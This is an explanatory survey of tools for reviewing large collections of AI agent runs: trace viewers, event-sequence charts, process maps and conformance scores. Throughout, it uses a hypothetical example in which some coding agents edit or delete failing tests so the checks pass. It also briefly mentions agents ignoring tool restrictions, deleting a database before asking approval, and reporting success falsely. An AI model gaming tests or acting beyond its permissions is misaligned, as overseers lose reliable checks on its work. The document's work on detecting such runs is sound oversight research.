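In the case study, a developer examined five runs of Magentic-One, a multi-agent system from Microsoft. The agents had to work out which shares to buy and sell to rebalance a portfolio. None of the runs completed the task, but some got further. In the weaker runs, the web-browsing agent kept returning to the same sites, while in the stronger ones the lead agent switched to writing a program that fetched the prices. The logs showed that the sites had blocked the browsing agent with tests meant to keep out bots. The developer suggested that Magentic-One should detect such dead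 ends and change its approach sooner.

The logs support this explanation, so the case study shows that someone can use InconLens to get from an overview to a specific cause. But the developer had helped design the tool over the previous six months, and nobody tested her remedy. The set also had no fully successful run, so the case doesn't show how well the tool serves its main purpose of explaining why the same agents sometimes succeed and sometimes fail.

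Yan and colleagues also interviewed five developers who hadn't worked on the tool. The developers explored the same five runs in sessions of about 70 minutes, praised the milestones and the flow diagram, and rated the mental demand at 2.8 out of 7. One said comparing logs by hand used to take hours. The study didn't compare InconLens with another tool or check whether the developers' diagnoses were right, so it gives no evidence that InconLens helped them find causes faster or more accurately.

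Runs A and B would probably look the same in InconLens. Their milestones might be "failing tests identified", "repair finished" and "all tests pass". The lead agent receives the same report in both runs, so its messages would suggest that both runs reached all three milestones. The model that judges completion would detect a difference only if it examined the subagent's edit. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this model can make mistakes, and that common milestones are hard to find when runs take very different paths.

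### Comparing whole experiments

Developers usually test a change to an agent on many tasks at once. *SEAVIEW* (Bula, Pujar and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that compares a baseline experiment with one that includes the change. The tool lists the tasks that only the changed agent solved and those that only the baseline solved. This is more informative than two success rates, which can be equal even if the agents solved different tasks. From the list, the developer can open both runs of a task or the code that each produced.

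But a task can switch lists by chance. Suppose the changed agent gains 18 tasks and loses 10. If the change had no effect, each of these 28 tasks would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time. The developer needs more runs before concluding that the change helped.

Some losses may have nothing to do with the agent's decisions. SeaView has a separate view for problems such as a model timeout, a failed test environment or a run reaching its step limit. Checking this view first can save a developer from reading a run that failed because a server was down.

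Bula and colleagues asked ten researchers and developers about their current practice. Nine considered the comparison useful, and seven had already done it without SeaView, typically in 10 to 30 minutes per comparison. Bula and colleagues did not time anyone using SeaView, and they say its side-by-side view of runs and code changes still needs improvement.

#### A hundred solution trees

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents*, compare runs of AIDE, an agent that writes machine-learning programs. AIDE writes several drafts, then repeatedly fixes a broken program or improves the best working one. Each run produces 30 programs, which form a tree with each new version attached to the one it came from. Wang and colleagues ran AIDE 20 times with each of five language models on a house-price prediction task, for a total of 100 trees and 3,000 programs.

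The overview reduces each tree to a small pie chart, with working programs in green and broken ones in red. An arc around the pie shows the total running time. Each model has its own row of pies, so it is easy to see that the third model produced far more broken programs than the others.

A count of the software packages each program used showed why. The third model relied heavily on LightGBM, which wasn't installed. Other models also tried missing packages but were better at finding substitutes. One expert concluded that the third model might be less flexible rather than worse, and might have done much better with LightGBM installed. The pie charts alone would have suggested that it was bad at programming.

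The tool groups similar runs by tree-edit distance, which counts the changes, such as adding or removing a node, that turn one tree into another. A reviewer can then examine one tree from each group. The distance compares the shapes of the trees, so two runs with different bugs can end up in the same group. Most of the third model's trees were wide and shallow, because AIDE starts a new draft when it has no working program to improve.

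A line-by-line comparison of the programs themselves marks many changes that make no difference, such as a new variable name or comment. The tool therefore also converts each program into a tree of its operations, standardizes the variable names, removes printed messages and compares the simplified versions. In one run, this showed that AIDE had produced functionally identical programs in attempts 23 to 29. The waste was easy to miss because nothing had crashed. In a benchmark that developers often use with AIDE, each repeat could take up to nine hours of computing time.

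Five machine-learning scientists, including two who had helped define the system's requirements, used it in case studies. They found that AIDE kept reintroducing bugs it had already fixed, because its debugging prompt didn't include the earlier failures. They proposed adding a list of known bugs to the prompt. The scientists said they had missed the repeated bugs in their usual work, but Wang and colleagues didn't run a controlled test of whether the scientists would have found these problems without the system.

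## Summarizing thousands of runs as trees and flow diagrams

The overview by Wang and colleagues gives each of its 100 runs a separate pie chart, which would be hard to read with thousands of runs. A reviewer of a larger collection needs a chart that merges runs with the same steps, to see what the agents usually did and where they diverged.

### LifeFlow's tree

HCIL's *EventFlow*, a project page, describes how the laboratory's tools developed. LifeLines2 displayed every record in a collection, and its successor LifeFlow summarized them all in one picture. The picture is a prefix tree, which merges sequences for as long as they begin with the same events:

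1. Put all records in one group.
2. Split the group by the type of the first event, so that each type starts a branch.
3. Split each branch by the type of the next event, and continue until the records end.
4. Draw each branch as a vertical bar, colored by event type. If the chart is *H* pixels high and covers *N* records, a branch with *n* records gets a bar *Hn/N* pixels high.
5. Make the gap between two successive bars proportional to the mean time between those events.

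This example uses 100 invented runs of the task from run A and counts only tool calls. All 100 agents run the tests and read the source file. Then 70 edit the source file and rerun the tests, 20 edit the test file and rerun the tests, and 10 stop. In the sketch below, each line represents ten runs. `T` means running the tests, `R` reading a file, `S` editing the source file and `F` editing the test file.

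```
T   R   S   T
T   R   S   T
T   R   S   T
T   R   S   T
T   R   S   T
T   R   S   T
T   R   S   T
T   R   F   T
T   R   F   T
T   R
```

| Bar | Runs | Height on a 600-pixel chart |
|---|---|---|
| First test run | 100 | 600 pixels |
| Read source file | 100 | 600 pixels |
| Edit source file | 70 | 420 pixels |
| Second test run, after a source edit | 70 | 420 pixels |
| Edit test file | 20 | 120 pixels |
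| Second test run, after a test-file edit | 20 | 120 pixels |

The last column has two bars because the tree never rejoins branches that have split. The ten runs that have stopped leave a blank area 60 pixels high. Six bars represent 380 tool calls, and the edits to the test file are easy to see. A reviewer still has to open those 20 runs because some of the edits may be legitimate.

The gaps show only averages. Suppose 69 of the 70 agents edit the source file 20 seconds after reading it, and the last one takes 2,000 seconds. The mean is 48 seconds, which doesn't describe any of the runs. *EventBox* (Montana, Magallanes and colleagues, 2025) proposes a display that draws every event as a point, marks the quartiles with lines, and shades outliers separately, so the slow run would stand apart from the rest.

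### EventFlow and the asthma records

LifeFlow worked mainly with point events, but the U.S. Army Pharmacovigilance Center, which studies drug safety, needed intervals because a prescription lasts for weeks. Its researchers were studying long-acting beta agonists (LABAs), asthma drugs that doctors should prescribe only when other treatments haven't worked. They wanted to know whether patients had received milder drugs before and after a LABA, as the guidelines recommend. *Temporal Event Sequence Simplification* (Monroe, Lan and colleagues, 2013) describes how the Maryland group rebuilt LifeFlow as EventFlow to answer such questions.

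The first chart of the center's 100 patients looked like "confetti", with 2,724 bars averaging 1.14% of the display's height. Each patient took up 1%, so the average bar contained little more than one patient and the tree had merged almost nothing.

This happens when records are long and varied, because two records that differ at one step stay separate from then on. Agent runs have the same problem. Richards and colleagues counted an average of about 46 tool calls per coding run on GitHub. If two agents had a 90% chance of making the same type of call at each step, they would match for all 46 steps less than 1% of the time (0.9⁴⁶ ≈ 0.008).

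The asthma researchers began with a narrow question about data quality. The data marked one LABA prescription per patient as the "first", but whoever set the rule had checked only the previous three months, and some patients had older prescriptions. Would a six-month rule exclude many of them? Three filters reduced the chart to what the researchers needed:

| Records and events shown | Bars | Average height | Patients per bar |
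|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2,724 | 1.14% | 1.1 |
| Only the 26 patients with an earlier LABA prescription | 993 | 4.69% | 1.2 |
| Only their LABA prescriptions and the "first" marker | 99 | 15.01% | 3.9 |
| Only events within six months of the marker | 35 | 22.75% | 5.9 |

The last column divides the average height by one patient's share of the display. Removing 74 patients made the bars four times as tall but merged few additional records. Most of the merging came from hiding event types. The final chart showed that the six-month rule would exclude only one patient, so the researchers kept the data they had.

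For the main question about treatment, they simplified the full dataset in a separate series of steps. This cut the chart from over 2,700 bars to 492 and raised the average height to 2.08%, or about two patients per bar. The largest reductions came from three steps:

- Replacing each LABA and inhaled steroid prescribed together with a single combined treatment removed 633 bars.
- Limiting the chart to six months on either side of the new LABA prescription removed 632.
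- Joining prescriptions for the same drug that were no more than 14 days apart removed 543.

The researchers immediately noticed that many patients had received no other treatment in the six months before their LABA. But the display would have had the same blank area if the analysts had filtered out a drug that should have counted as a milder treatment.

### What simplification can delete

EventFlow has filters, which remove records or events, and transformations, which change how events appear. Its most flexible transformation is search and replace. The user draws a pattern of events and its replacement, and the program changes every match.

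Each operation can also remove evidence that a reviewer of agent runs needs:

| Operation | Use in the asthma study | Possible loss in agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Filter records | Keep patients with an earlier LABA | Keeping only runs whose final tests fail removes run A |
| Filter event types | Hide other drugs | Hiding edits to test files makes 20 agents appear to rerun the tests without changing anything |
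| Filter by time | Keep the months around a prescription | A 30-second window after the first failing result cuts off run A's edit, which comes after 45 seconds |
| Merge intervals | Join successive prescriptions | Run A's test runs are 55 seconds apart. Joining them hides the drop from 40 tests to 37 |
| Merge event types | Combine three low-dose treatments | Calling both edits "edit file" produces one bar of 90 runs |
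| Search and replace | Combine drugs prescribed together | Replacing "edit, run tests" with "repair" labels all 90 runs as repaired |

Monroe and colleagues warn that users exploring without a specific question may oversimplify the data and miss something. EventFlow therefore keeps a list of replacements and lets users undo them. In an analysis of a basketball game, the group first merged as many event types as possible, then separated them when a question required it. This could work for agent runs too, as long as the reviewer remembers to separate the edits.

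Even with these tools, many analysts didn't know where to start. Mauriello, Shneiderman and colleagues (2016), in *Simplifying Overviews of Temporal Event Sequences*, suggest beginning with only two event types. Their program can rank the pairs, for example by how many records contain both types. For the 100 runs, this ranking would put test runs and source-file reads first, because every run contains both, and the resulting chart would show no edits. They also propose a grid with a small chart for each type and each pair. The 100 runs have four types, so the grid would contain ten charts, including one that shows only the 20 edits to the test file. A reviewer would find the tampering much sooner with the grid, but it grows quickly, to 55 charts for ten types.

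### Outflow's merged graph

A tree keeps two groups of records apart even if they later reach the same situation. *Exploring Flow, Factors, and Outcomes of Temporal Event Sequences* (Wongsuphasawat and Gotz, 2012) describes Outflow, which joins them again. Wongsuphasawat and Gotz built it at IBM, originally to study how heart failure develops, using 6,328 patient records and 18 possible symptoms.

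Outflow defines a patient's state as the set of symptoms observed so far, regardless of order. A patient who had ankle swelling and then a cough reaches the same state as one who had the cough first. Each state is a rectangle whose height shows the number of patients, and bands connect it to the states that came next. Color shows the average outcome, from red (bad) to green (good). Each band also has a separate block whose width shows the average time between states.

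This merging saves a lot of space. If five types of event can each occur once, in any order, a prefix tree may need 326 nodes, including its root, while Outflow needs at most 32. The graph's size depends on the number of states, so a graph of nine million records could be as small as a graph of nine.

Wongsuphasawat and Gotz assume that events are persistent and that their order doesn't matter when deciding which records to merge. Neither assumption is safe for agent runs. In the heart-failure version, only the first occurrence of a symptom counts. Applied to the 100 runs, that rule would drop the second test run, so an agent that edited the code and never retested it would end in the same state as one that retested it. Outflow's soccer version counts repeated goals, and a similar count of test runs would help. But "test, edit, test" and "test, test, edit" would still end in the same state,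 even though only the first sequence tests the edit.

The colors could mislead developers if the outcome measure is wrong. Suppose the final tests pass in 56 of the 70 runs that edit the source file and in all 20 that edit the test file. If the outcome is passing tests, the honest repairs score 0.8 and appear yellowish green, while the tampering scores 1.0 and appears pure green. A developer looking for the best strategy would be drawn to the wrong branch. Outflow can also simplify the graph by merging states with similar average outcomes, which in this case might put both kinds of edit in one gray box.

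#### The user study

Twelve people who were not soccer experts used Outflow to answer questions about Manchester United's 61 matches in the 2010–11 season. After about 15 minutes of training and some practice questions, each did nine test tasks. They made three mistakes in 108 answers (97.2% correct), and average times ranged from 5.33 to 64.22 seconds.

Two of the mistakes were on the question of whether the team was more likely to win or lose after conceding the first goal. The color of that state showed the answer, but one participant tried to average the colors of all the later paths, and the other looked only at the largest path. Thick or long bands can evidently distract people from the mark that answers their question.

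Every participant correctly identified what happened least often after the team conceded the first goal, taking about nine seconds on average. But they had only a few branches to compare, and they knew from the question where to look. The study therefore shows that beginners can read a fairly small Outflow graph, but not that they would find a rare path in a large one. It also didn't compare Outflow with a tree or any other display.

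### What a tree and a merged graph each hide

Suppose all 100 agents also read the project's instructions, some before the first test run and others just after it. A tree splits the runs where the order differs, so the 20 edits to the test file end up on two branches. With several such variations, one common behavior can look like many rare ones. Outflow would bring the runs back together, because they contain the same events by the time of the edit.

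That merging hides how the order of earlier events relates to what happens later. Suppose an agent needs a person's approval to delete a database. Some agents ask before deleting it, and others ask afterwards. Both groups reach the state "asked and deleted". The graph still shows two routes into that state, but it combines everything that happens afterwards, including the outcomes.

In a milder example from the soccer data, the average outcome after a score of 2–2 was 0.73 if Manchester United had come from behind and 0.67 if it had lost a lead. The colors of the two routes were hard to tell apart, so participants had to point at them to get the numbers. Pointing at a state also highlights the full paths of its records, which restores some of the missing history.

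Van der Linden, Willemsen and colleagues compared seven views in *A Comparative User Study on Control‐Flow Visualizations of Event Log Data*, including an icicle plot (the layout that LifeFlow uses) and a Sankey diagram (which resembles Outflow). Among 48 participants, the Sankey diagram, a timeline of sequence variants, and the directly-follows graph, a type of process map, significantly outperformed other views, but the icicle plot did not. This is some evidence for flow diagrams, although the result depends on the tasks chosen.

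### Automatic summaries

EventFlow's users decide what to remove. Other programs automatically select a few important events or sequences, usually by frequency.

CoreFlow finds the most common event type, adds it to the summary and separates the sequences that contain it from those that don't. In the sequences that contain it, CoreFlow discards everything up to the event's first occurrence and repeats the process on what remains. It stops when the remaining events fall below a minimum frequency.

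In the 100 runs, CoreFlow could first select "run tests" and then "read source file", which both occur in every run. In the remaining parts, "run tests" occurs 90 times, source edits 70 times and test-file edits 20 times. CoreFlow therefore selects "run tests" again and discards the edits before it. The summary becomes "run tests, read source file, run tests", and lowering the minimum frequency doesn't restore the edits. SentenTree, originally a program for summarizing tweets, also searches the parts that CoreFlow discards, so it could recover both kinds of edit. With a minimum frequency of 25%, it would keep only the source edit.

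Sequence Synopsis groups similar sequences and represents each group by one pattern. It looks for a small set of patterns that can be turned back into the original sequences with few changes. If "test, read, edit source, test" were the only pattern for the 100 runs, each of the 20 runs with a test-file edit would need one change. A second pattern for those runs would avoid 20 changes, which may justify the extra space. If only one run edited the test file, a second pattern would avoid one change, and the program would probably leave that run in the larger group.

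#### How people rated the summaries

*A Comparative Evaluation of Visual Summarization Techniques for Event Sequences* (Zinat, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared the three methods with 180 participants. The study used six datasets, including hospital visits, a basketball game and academic careers. It took known findings from each, such as the finding that 8 of 40 professors had no publications or conferences after their promotion. Participants saw a summary and rated from 1 to 7 how well it matched the finding. Each person rated all three methods on three findings, giving 1,620 ratings in total.

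| Method | Average rating | Share of the complaints about missing key events |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence Synopsis | 3.86 | 15.2% |
| SentenTree | 3.35 | 38.2% |
| CoreFlow | 2.95 | 46.5% |

The differences were statistically significant but small, and even the best method scored below the middle of the scale. Participants commented most often on missing events. Sequence Synopsis also took people the longest to read, roughly 50% longer than CoreFlow, and took about an hour to process a dataset of 1,000 sequences. The other two methods finished every dataset in under a minute.

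Zinat and colleagues recommend Sequence Synopsis for data with many important events that occur only sporadically. This advice needs some caution for agent review, because participants already knew the finding and only had to judge whether the picture matched it. The "anomalies" were also fairly common, at 8 of 40 professors (20%), the same share as the test-file edits in the 100 runs. The lowest minimum frequency tested for CoreFlow and SentenTree was 5%, which would exclude any event that occurred in fewer than 320 of the AI Security Institute's 6,390 hacking attempts.

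### How a serious run becomes a hairline

Corpus views for agents also emphasize common behavior. The Sankey diagram by Jyu and colleagues summarizes 3,973 coding runs by phase and has a slider that hides the thinnest bands. The developers who advised Yan and colleagues on InconLens wanted milestones that recur across runs, because extracting every piece of information made the traces too noisy. One of them also wanted to see abnormal or rare paths, which are hard to show in a chart built from recurring milestones.

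Text summaries can lose rare runs as well. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes a method that uses a model to extract behaviors from runs, groups similar behaviors and names each group from a representative sample. Like Annotrace's sample of ten runs, such a sample can easily miss a rare fault. *TraceDance* (2026) applied a similar method to the tasks in 20,000 sessions from the agent programs Claude Code and OpenClaw. For sessions with compactions, the model read only the conversation before the first compaction. That is probably enough to identify the task, but a summary of behavior made this way would miss anything the agent did later.

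*Insights Generator* (2026) instructs its investigating agent not to generalize from fewer than 20 traces in a comparison. This rule makes sense for estimating how often something happens, but it can draw attention away from rare cases, and it isn't a good reason to leave a single harmful run unread.

A defect can also be hard to spot because every run shares it. In *Semantic Feature Analysis*, David, Mulian and colleagues (2026) use records of earlier runs to improve an agent's instructions. They check for shared defects separately, because comparing successful and failed runs can't reveal them. If all 100 agents deleted the failing tests, LifeFlow would draw an orderly row of full-height bars, with no sign of a problem.

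On a chart 900 pixels high, a band representing one of the 6,390 hacking attempts would be 0.14 pixels thick, and one representing a single run from the 141,006 in Anthropic's July review would be 0.006 pixels thick. The software may omit such a band or draw it as a hairline that few people would notice. Outflow puts a circle at the end of each path to keep small endings visible, but it also has a filter that removes small groups.

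A viewer can make a rare harmful run easier to spot by marking runs that match a rule, such as "edited a test file", before it merges them. It could then put a fixed-size symbol on any band that contains a marked run and exempt that band from the frequency filter. Making every band at least three pixels thick wouldn't work for large, varied collections. If all 6,390 runs took different paths, the chart would need to be 19,170 pixels high, and the one harmful path would look the same as thousands of harmless ones.

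Another option is to put a grid beside the flow diagram, with one square per run. A 900-by-900-pixel grid fits all 6,390 runs as squares about 11 pixels across, so a single colored square would be easy to find and click. The coloring still depends on someone having thought of the right rule, so a run with a harmful action that no rule covers would stay gray like thousands of others.

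## Drawing a process map and checking runs against it

A prefix tree keeps branches apart once they have split, so it grows with the variety of the runs. A process map stays small because it gives each type of event a single node, wherever that event occurs in a run. These maps come from process mining, a field that uses the records in an organization's computer systems to find out how its processes actually work. The field also includes conformance checking, which compares those records with the process the organization intended.

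### The event log and two simple views of it

Process mining starts from an event log, a table with one row per event. Each row needs a case (the execution that the event belongs to), an activity (the type of event) and a time. In the expense-claim example from *Towards Multi-Faceted Visual Process Analytics* (van den Elzen, Jans and colleagues, 2025), each claim is a case, and its activities include "create travel report" and "attach receipt".

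For agents, the natural choice is to treat each run as a case and each type of tool call as an activity. Model calls are usually better left out. The agent loop puts one between almost any two tool calls, so including them would turn the map into a star with the model in the middle.

Subagents make it harder to decide what counts as a case. If all of run A is one case, its sequence is "run tests, read source file, edit test file, run tests". If each agent is a separate case, the lead agent's case contains only the first test run and the subagent's contains the other three calls, so the map no longer shows that the edit came after a failing test.

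The simplest view of an event log is a variant list, which groups cases with the same sequence of activities. The 100 invented runs from the previous section have three variants:

| Variant | Runs |
|---|---|
| Run tests, read source file, edit source file, run tests | 70 |
| Run tests, read source file, edit test file, run tests | 20 |
| Run tests, read source file | 10 |

The edits to the test file are easy to see on the second line, but real lists are much longer. In *A practitioner's guide to process mining*, van der Aalst (2019) simulated 10,000 cases of a process with only seven activities, some of them in parallel. The cases fell into 1,159 variants, and the most common variant covered 96 cases.

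A dotted chart shows every event. *Timeline-based Process Discovery* (Kaur, Mendling and colleagues, 2024) describes it as colored dots along a time axis, with the color showing the activity. Each case normally has its own row. All dots are the same size, so run A's deletion is easy to see. With thousands of runs, though, the rows become too thin to tell apart.

### Building the map for the 100 runs

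The usual process map is a directly-follows graph. A program builds it in four steps:

1. Add a start and an end to every run.
2. Draw one node for each activity and label it with the number of times the activity occurs.
3. For every pair of activities, count how often one comes immediately after the other in the same run.
4. Draw an arrow for each pair that occurs, labeled with its count.

The 100 runs contain 190 test runs, 100 reads of the source file, 70 edits to the source file and 20 edits to the test file. Eight arrows connect these four nodes with the start and the end:

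| From | To | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Run tests | 100 |
| Run tests | Read source file | 100 |
| Read source file | Edit source file | 70 |
| Read source file | Edit test file | 20 |
| Read source file | End | 10 |
| Edit source file | Run tests | 70 |
| Edit test file | Run tests | 20 |
| Run tests | End | 90 |

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (*Automata from Agent Traces*, 2026) get essentially the same graph by building a prefix tree and merging all nodes that have the same latest activity. The graph has one node per activity plus a start node, however many runs there are. On twelve public collections of agent runs, their maps had between 7 and 43 nodes, and each took a fraction of a second to build.

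### Loops that no run repeats

The map shows an agent's two test runs as one node, so the arrows form a loop from testing to reading to editing and back to testing. No agent reads the source file twice in a run, but the loop makes it look as if agents repeat these steps until the tests pass.

The map can't show whether any agent tried an honest repair before it edited the tests, because different runs can produce the same counts. For example, replacing one run that repaired the source file and one that edited the test file with the following two runs would leave every count in the table unchanged. In the first, the agent runs the tests and stops. In the second, it runs the tests, reads the source file, edits it, runs the tests again, reads the source file again, edits the test file and runs the tests once more.

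The percentages are also misleading. Of the 190 test runs, 100 are followed by a read of the source file and 90 by the end of the agent's run, so an agent that has just run the tests seems to have a 53% chance of reading the file next. In fact, it always reads the file after the first test run and never after the second. *Visually Representing History Dependencies in Event Logs* calls this kind of pattern a history dependency, because what happens next depends on events before the current one.

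Montana and colleagues found a similar loop in records of Italian traffic fines. The map had arrows in both directions between "payment" and "add penalty", as if drivers kept paying and incurring new penalties. A timeline of the same cases showed that some drivers paid several times but each case had only one penalty. When an activity repeats immediately, it gets an arrow back to itself, but the arrow doesn't show whether the activity happened three times in a row or eight.

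Steps that can happen in any order also create loops in the map. If some agents read the project's instructions before the first test run and others just after it, the map has arrows in both directions between the two steps, even though each agent read the instructions only once. In van der Aalst's simulation, this made the map almost fully connected. Runs with parallel subagents are likely to have the same problem, since their steps interleave differently each time.

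One way to remove the loop in the 100 runs is to split the shared node into "first test run" and "later test run". But splitting every repeated activity in a long run would bring back the clutter the map was meant to remove. Montana and colleagues suggest showing a timeline next to the map, so that readers can check whether any case went around a loop.

### What filtering does to the numbers

Real maps are often too dense to read, so most programs have sliders that hide rare variants, activities or arrows. If a reviewer of the 100 runs hides arrows with counts below 25, both the arrow into "edit test file" and the arrow out of it disappear. The map then shows only a loop of honest repairs. The reviewer could detect the other runs only from mismatched counts, because 100 reads now lead to only 70 edits, and the arrows into the 190 test runs add up to only 170.

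To hide an activity correctly, a program must delete its events from the log and count the pairs again. If the edits to the test file were hidden this way, the map would show 20 agents going straight from reading the source file to running the tests. Van der Aalst found that most commercial programs instead removed the node and its arrows from the finished map, which would leave out those 20 transitions.

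His example has 1,000 cases. Half go from *a* to *b* to *c* with a day between steps, and half go from *a* to *c* in ten days. With *b* hidden, the map should show 1,000 transitions from *a* to *c* with an average of six days. The programs instead showed 500 transitions with an average of ten days. When he reduced the larger simulation to as few arrows as possible, two leading programs drew different maps from the same data. These tests date from 2019, so current versions may behave differently.

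The sliders make such errors hard to notice. Zerbato, Hadar and colleagues point out in *Interactivity* that most process-mining programs don't preview the effect of a filter. Each new setting replaces the whole map, so analysts have to take screenshots or compare the versions from memory.

A node's position on the page is also a poor guide to when its activity happens. Kaur and colleagues found that only 4 of 24 activities in a standard drawing of a bank's loan applications were in positions that matched their order in time. They propose placing each activity by its average time since the start of the case. This works less well for repeated activities. In Run A, tests start at seconds 10 and 95, so their node would be placed at second 52.5, when no test was running.

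### How well people read process maps

Despite these problems, people answer some questions well with directly-follows graphs. A 2026 study by van der Linden and colleagues found an advantage for these graphs, variant timelines and Sankey diagrams. It also tested Petri nets, process trees and BPMN (a standard notation for business flowcharts). These models are more formal and, unlike directly-follows graphs, can explicitly show that two steps may happen in parallel.

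The directly-follows graph was significantly better than most of the others for identifying the most frequent activity. It also worked well for finding loops of three consecutive events, a task participants found hard to answer correctly. Testing, reading and editing form a loop of this length in the map of the 100 runs, but a reviewer still has to check whether any agent repeated it.

The participants performed well with the graph but didn't prefer it, so preference alone would have been a bad reason to choose another view. Those who didn't understand the graph liked it even less. Understanding also affected how many answers were correct, so a short explanation of what the arrows count might improve both accuracy and preference.

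The more formal models can also be hard to read. Brinkman, Mannhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability challenges for discovered process models*, watched 12 people, from novices to experts, work with models that a commercial program had generated from event logs. The most common problem, with 11 reports, was confusion between the symbols for a choice, parallel steps and a loop. The program marked a choice with a cross and parallel steps with a plus sign, which look much alike when the user zooms out. In a model of the 100 runs, a reader who mistook a choice for parallel steps would read "edit the source file or the test file" as "edit both".

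Seven reports in the same study included a request for a way to remove rare arrows. Such a filter would make the models easier to read, but it would also hide the test-file edits.

### Checking runs against a permitted process

A map built from runs shows what agents did, including any steps they should not have taken, so conformance checking needs a separate description of what they are allowed to do. For example, the permitted process for the 100 runs might be to run the tests, read the source file, edit it and run the tests again.

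Rehse, Grohs and colleagues (2025), in *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking*, describe alignment as the most advanced method in current use. It looks for the permitted sequence closest to the run and matches the two step by step, using three kinds of move:

- In a synchronous move, the same step occurs in the run and in the process. This costs nothing.
- In a log move, the run contains a step that the process doesn't allow at that point.
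- In a model move, the process requires a step that the run skipped.

If log moves and model moves cost 1 each, run A's best alignment costs 2:

```
Run A      run tests  read source  edit test file  -            run tests
Permitted  run tests  read source  -               edit source  run tests
Cost       0          0            1               1            0
```

Edit distance would count this as one change, but an alignment records an inserted step and a skipped one.

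The fitness of a run converts this cost into a score between 0 and 1:

fitness = 1 − (cost of the best alignment)/(cost in the worst case)

In the worst case, nothing matches, so each of the four steps in the run and the four steps in the process adds 1, for a total of 8. Run A's fitness is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

| Run | Cost | Worst case | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run B, which repairs the source file | 0 | 8 | 1.00 |
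| Run A, which deletes the failing tests | 2 | 8 | 0.75 |
| Run C, which reads both files before testing and then repairs the bug | 3 | 9 | 0.67 |
| A run that stops after reading the source file | 2 | 6 | 0.67 |

The run with the deleted tests scores higher than both a successful repair and a run in which the agent gave up. Fitness counts departures from the process regardless of how serious they are. A single departure also lowers the score less in a longer run. If a permitted process has 50 steps and an agent deletes tests in place of one of them, its fitness is 0.98. If both kinds of edit count as "edit file", run A scores a perfect 1.

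Averaging fitness across runs hides even more. The mean for the 100 runs is 0.92, although 20 of them edited the test file. In *Process Mining Meets Visual Analytics*, Rehse, Pufahl and colleagues examined nine academic and seven commercial programs and found that average fitness was the measure they displayed most often. A reviewer learns more from the individual log moves and model moves, since a list of inserted steps would show that 20 runs edited the test file.

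#### Rules instead of a fixed sequence

Agents can do a task properly in many ways, so a set of rules often suits them better than one fixed sequence. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) expresses rules about tool calls in a form of temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "a citation must eventually follow every search". Each rule has a weight, and a run's score is 1 minus the broken rules' share of the total weight.

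Four rules might cover the repair task: run the tests before the first edit, read a file before editing it, run the tests after the last edit, and never edit a test file. Run A breaks only the last rule. With equal weights it scores 0.75, the same as before. If the last rule has a weight of 7 and the others have a weight of 1 each, it scores 0.3. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that the weights strongly affect the score and that the logic doesn't determine them.

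Elkoussy and Perez's software can also check each tool call against the rules before the call runs, so it could have blocked run A's edit. It can't enforce a rule this way if the rule requires a later step, such as rerunning the tests, because the agent could still take that step at any point before the run ends.

The experiments tested seven language models on arithmetic procedures that needed between 2 and 50 tool calls. Blocking a call with a warning, but allowing it if the agent repeated it, improved compliance for five models. A stricter version that ended the run after repeated violations gave the worst results for four of the seven, because the agents had no chance to recover.

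### Who writes the permitted process

In Elkoussy and Perez's benchmark, a program carries out the correct procedure and generates the rules from it. A hospital or bank may have written procedures, but a user who asks an agent to fix failing tests usually has none. Even a rule against editing test files would be wrong if the tests were out of date.

For some agent work, the surrounding system imposes stages that a researcher can write down in advance. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) defines the life cycle of a pull request this way, then uses 29,585 pull requests involving five AI coding tools to calculate how often each tool's requests move from one stage to the next and how long they stay in each. The life cycle covers the handling of a finished change, which is much more regular than the work that produced it.

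Another option is to learn the permitted process from good runs. *AgentLens: Revealing The Lucky Pass Problem in SWE-Agent Evaluation* (2026), a different project from the viewer of the same name, combines several passing solutions into a reference for each coding task. The reference allows for more than one good approach, but it depends on what counts as passing. If a run only has to pass the project's own tests at the end, run A would qualify as an example for other runs.

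Learning the process from the most common runs is riskier. The two most common variants cover 90 of the 100 runs, and one of them edits the test file. A process learned from those 90 runs would permit the edit, and run A would have a fitness of 1.

### Process maps of real agent runs

In *Agentic AI Process Observability*, Fournier, Limonad and David (2025) ran a small calculator application 290 times on the same formula, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4/5. One agent broke up expressions, another calculated with arithmetic tools, and a manager was supposed to delegate the work. The map showed a rare call to a tool for evaluating parentheses, although the formula has none. In the logs, they found that the model had sometimes added parentheses itself.

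A second graph showed which tools each agent had used, and it revealed a more common fault. In most runs, the manager did arithmetic itself, despite instructions not to call tools. Fournier and colleagues concluded that the developer should explicitly give the manager an empty list of tools. They could recognize both faults because the intended division of work was written down and the correct steps were obvious.

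They also give a rule for how many runs a map needs. For a 95% chance of seeing a path at least once, the number of runs *n* must satisfy (1 − *p*)ⁿ < 0.05, where *p* is the share of runs that take the path. Their 290 runs were enough for paths that occur in about 1% of runs. A path that occurs once in 1,000 runs would require almost 3,000.

Raw agent records often need new labels before a program can map them. David and colleagues build their maps from OpenTelemetry traces and group model calls with the same standing instructions, so a developer doesn't have to define the nodes by hand. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) treats each chat session as a case. A language model reads all the sessions, writes a shared list of activities such as "request confirmation" and "confirm completion", and labels every turn. This gives different wordings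 of the same step one label, but a true report of success and a false one could both be labeled "confirm completion".

Companies have also started to sell this kind of analysis. SAP offers a connector for loading agent records into Signavio, its process-mining software, and a dashboard for examining them.

Cho and colleagues tested whether a run's fit with the map predicts failure. Their measure, replay fitness, is the share of a run's steps for which the map has an arrow. It was no better than chance at ranking failed runs above successful ones. They had built the maps from both failed and successful runs, so common failures fit perfectly. Run A would score 1 on the map of the 100 runs.

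Rare failures can score differently because Cho and colleagues drop an arrow that occurs only once, unless it is the only way out of its node. If only one run had edited the test file, the arrow from reading the source file to that edit would be dropped, and the run would score only 0.5. The deletion would then be missing from the map but stand out in the scores. Two such runs would be enough to keep the arrow and give both a perfect score.

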